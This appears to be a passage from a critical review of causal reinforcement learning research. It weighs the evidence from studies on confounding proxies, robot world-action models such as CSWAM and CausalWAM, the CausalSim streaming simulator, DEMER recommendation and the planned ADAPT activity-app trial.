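The study's main measure is the share of the drop in score from training to testing that a method avoids. It doesn't depend on how high the scores are, so a policy that always scored zero would avoid 100% of the drop. With a heavier pole, the causal policy avoided 99.8% of the drop, but it scored only 346 in training, compared with 490 for the standard policy.

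In study B, a hidden condition determines the best action in each episode. The causal policy uses a memory network to infer the condition, and on average it scores the same as a policy that is given the condition. The comparison policy does not infer the condition, so the gain could come from memory alone.

The hints in two of the tasks support this explanation. Each episode has 12 steps, and each hint is right 65% of the time in the easier task and 55% in the harder one. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over all 12 hints would be right about 85% and 63% of the time. But according to the survey, the network identified the condition with 100% accuracy. The missing information probably came from past rewards, which the network also receives. An ordinary policy with the same memory of rewards might do just as well. The learner also chooses its own actions, so the hidden condition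 affects the outcomes without confounding them.

In study C, the proxy could help the causal policy even without confounding, and a rough calculation shows how much. In the medical task, the best dose is 1 − U, where U is the patient's sensitivity, between 0 and 1. If sensitivities are spread evenly, the best single dose for everyone is 0.5, which differs from the ideal dose by 0.25 on average. A policy that estimates U with a typical error of 0.1 can adjust each dose and reduce that difference to about 0.08.

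According to the survey, the causal policy led at every level of confounding tested, and its lead grew as confounding became stronger, which is some evidence that confounding matters. A test to measure the effect of the adjustment should give both policies the proxy and have only one adjust for confounding. The difference in their performance should disappear when the log is unconfounded.

The same study tested predictions of how well policies would perform. The proxy reduced the average error from 0.39 to 0.20 and raised the correlation with the true values from about zero to 0.17. That correlation accounts for about 3% of the variance, which is too little for choosing a policy when mistakes are dangerous.

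In study D, the policy was trained on clear images of a racing track and then on distorted ones. The further training raised its score above its earlier level. The survey lists ordinary retraining of the whole network as a baseline but gives no scores for it, so we can't tell whether the causal version adapts better.

Study E trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. It scores each input by how strongly the prediction responds to it, then measures how much the scores vary between similar states. The network is an ordinary transition model with no separate equations or noise terms, although the survey calls it an SCM.

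The comparison with random scores is very weak. Uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.083, close to the 0.075 in the results. The survey also describes the random method as giving every input equal importance, but equal scores would have zero variance. Stability is also a poor measure of quality, because an explanation that named the same input every time would be perfectly stable even if it were wrong.

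The scores also describe the physics of the task rather than what determines the policy's actions. To test an explanation of the policy, a researcher could change the input with the highest score, hold the others fixed, and see whether the policy's action changes. They could then compare the results with those of standard explanation methods.

The survey recommends stricter tests than these studies used. It advises removing the causal components to check whether they contribute, and comparing the method against standard learners trained on varied data.

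### When "causal" means something else

Some methods called causal contain no structural causal model or causal graph. For example, *CSWAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model that learns to predict future video and actions together. The model extends an earlier one, FastWAM, with features from a pretrained video network and a short history of observations. "Causal" here means that when the model chooses an action, its attention mechanism uses current and past observations but no future ones.

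Limiting a network to past observations doesn't prevent causal confusion. In the earlier driving example, the dashboard light shows whether the brake was on a moment ago, so the network can still learn to rely on it.

The researchers tested both models on a real two-armed robot that sorted toys and folded towels. Each figure is the success rate in 20 trials.

| Changes from training | Sorting, FastWAM | Sorting, CSWAM | Folding, FastWAM | Folding, CSWAM |
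|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | 65% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Also lighting and tabletop | 25% | 95% | 5% | 40% |
| Also objects and containers | 10% | 75% | 0% | 10% |

Success rose from 33 of 120 trials (27.5%) to 84 of 120 (70.0%). This is strong evidence that CSWAM performs better under these visual changes, although the last folding result, two successes against none, could easily be chance. Lighting and tabletop changed together, so the test doesn't show which reduced success more.

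It is also unclear which part of CSWAM produced the gain. The researchers removed parts only in simulation, with training data that already included varied scenes. Removing the history in that setting reduced success by less than two percentage points. In a harder simulated test with new scenes, CSWAM scored 45.2% and FastWAM 10.2% when both were first trained on a large set of robot data. Without that earlier training, they scored 9.4% and 1.8%. Much of CSWAM's success therefore depended on combining the new components with the extra data.

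A separate benchmark changed seven kinds of condition one at a time. When the camera moved, CSWAM's success rate was 85.9% and FastWAM's was 16.4%. The gap was much smaller when the robot started in a different position, at 52.1% against 44.5%. The paper is inconsistent about whether CSWAM had the extra robot training in this comparison. If it did, the training may explain part of the difference.

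*CausalWAM* (2026) is closer to the causal methods in this field because it tries to select the parts of an image that determine the right action. Its baseline uses the same demonstrations and training procedure, and lacks only the selection component and a penalty that keeps the selection small. On 17 simulated household tasks, with 100 episodes each, average success rose from 24% to 43%. The gain is much too large to be due to luck in the episodes, and because the baseline is so closely matched, the selection component and penalty probably caused it. A version that selected the same number of image parts at random would show whether the choice of parts matters. Some further checks used only the four tasks on which the method had succeeded most often, so their results may not hold for the other tasks.

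### From the simulator to routine service

Practical evidence falls into four levels: simulation; tests on laboratory hardware, where researchers control a real machine's surroundings; field trials, which involve real users or working conditions for a limited time; and routine service, where an operator relies on the system day to day. The table shows the most realistic evidence in each area from the studies discussed here.

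| Area | Most realistic setting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Laboratory hardware | A mobile robot with causal credit assignment; CIVIL's robot arm |
| Driving | Simulator | FUSION and counterfactual checks of driving policies |
| Medicine | Simulator and past patient records | ADAPT field trial planned for autumn 2026 |
| Networks | Field trial | Video streaming tuned with CausalSim |
| Recommendation | Company deployment | DEMER at Didi Chuxing, though its model may not capture confounding |

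None of these studies documents a policy in routine service that has both an explicit SCM of hidden confounding and a published measurement of its benefit. Companies may use policies with such SCMs without publishing the results.

The clearest field result comes from video streaming. A streaming algorithm chooses the quality of each short piece of video. Higher quality makes the file larger, and the video stalls if the file arrives too late. Engineers often test new algorithms by replaying recorded download speeds, but those speeds depend partly on the choices of the algorithm in use at the time, because small files can finish downloading before the connection reaches full speed.

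Suppose a viewer has four seconds of video buffered, and the log shows a 2-megabit file arriving at 1 megabit per second. A new algorithm would have requested an 8-megabit file instead. An ordinary simulator keeps the recorded speed, so it predicts an eight-second download and a four-second stall. But if the larger file would have arrived at 2 megabits per second, the download would have taken four seconds and the video would not have stalled.

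Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, address this problem with two equations:

download speed = f(file size, hidden network conditions)

next state = g(current state, download speed, file size)

The data came from Puffer, a research service that randomly assigns streaming algorithms to real viewers. Because assignment is random, hidden network conditions should have the same distribution under every algorithm. CausalSim searches for conditions that meet this requirement and explain the recorded speeds. It then replays each session under the same conditions with a new algorithm, using the same steps as the counterfactual methods described earlier.

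Nobody can check an individual replay, because each viewer had only one algorithm at a time. But researchers can leave out all the data from one algorithm, predict its overall results from the others' data, and compare the prediction with the actual results. On more than ten months of data, CausalSim's errors in predicting the stall rate were at most 28%, compared with 49–68% for a simulator designed by experts and 29–187% for one based on ordinary supervised learning.

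Alomar and colleagues then used CausalSim to tune an existing algorithm, BOLA1, and ran the new version on Puffer. It stalled 2.6 times less than the old version and 0.7 times as much as BBA, a standard alternative, with similar picture quality. The expert-designed simulator had predicted that it would stall 1.34 times as much as BBA, so a developer who relied on that simulator would probably have rejected the improved version. The test with real viewers supported the causal simulator's prediction over the non-causal one's, which is stronger evidence than a higher score alone. It is still a single case, and these figures don't show how well a version tuned with the expert-designed simulator would have performed.

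The evidence from recommendation is harder to interpret. *Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (Shang, Qin and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulator built from records at the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing, where software recommends driving programmes to drivers. The method, DEMER, trains three linked networks to represent the platform, the drivers and a hidden influence on them. Shang and colleagues deployed DEMER and report a significant improvement in the company's test.

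However, the hidden network in their equations takes the platform's recommendation as an input and then influences the driver's response. It therefore lies between the two, whereas a confounder would influence both. Together, the hidden and driver networks use the same recorded inputs as an ordinary model of driver behaviour, so the gain could come from using a more flexible network. Comparing them with an ordinary driver model of the same size would test this.

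*Tree based Progressive Regression Model for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-video Recommendation* (2023) uses an explicit causal graph. It builds separate prediction trees for different values of a confounder, as back-door adjustment requires. But the model only predicts how long people will watch a video. A platform still needs a policy to decide what to recommend, and better predictions may not lead to better recommendations.

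In medicine, the planned ADAPT trial will test an app that encourages physical activity. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning system that 75 people will use for 36 weeks. Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, it will decide whether to suggest activity. This gives up to 432 decisions per person but at most 36 weekly measurements of how the person feels about being active.

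Experts drew a causal graph to help the system learn from so little data. On one path, a suggestion increases activity and improves how the person expects to feel about it, which raises the next weekly score. On another, too many suggestions make the app seem less useful, which reduces engagement and lowers later scores. The graph determines which measurements the system uses and helps it credit earlier suggestions for later results.

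The trial has no results yet, and the evidence so far comes from a simulator based on an earlier trial. If the simulator contains the same causal paths as the system's graph, good performance there can't show that the graph is right. The real trial will provide better evidence. The system will make each suggestion with a known probability, normally between 10% and 90%, so analysts can estimate the effects of suggestions without hidden confounding. To find out how much the graph contributes, the researchers would also need a group whose system learns without the graph.

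*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes how researchers are preparing a fifth deployment of HeartSteps, the activity app that ADAPT also uses. Causal graphs help them choose the system's inputs and short-term goals and design simulations. The survey doesn't present a health benefit from using the graphs.

Evidence for driving is less advanced. Deng and colleagues describe work by Hart and Knoll (2020), who used counterfactual simulations to check driving policies before deployment and reported far fewer collisions. Those results came from the BARK-ML driving simulator, and FUSION's came from MetaDrive. Neither simulator can show how often a policy would cause a collision on a public road.

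*A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists many robot studies that used simulators such as robosuite, MuJoCo and CausalWorld. The tests on real robots described earlier are more realistic, but they took place in spaces that researchers had arranged, and the mobile robot made fewer than a hundred runs. A field trial would have to include ordinary users, unplanned obstacles and wear on the machine.

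A field trial tests only particular versions of a policy. *Just Trial Once* (2025) gives an SCM of a randomised trial in which outcomes depend on a person's circumstances, the software's output and the software's overall accuracy. Accuracy could matter if, for example, doctors stop following advice from a tool that is often wrong. A new version might then affect a patient differently even when it gives the same advice as the old one. After a major update, an operator can randomly assign cases to the old or new version and compare the rates of the harm specified in the safety limit.
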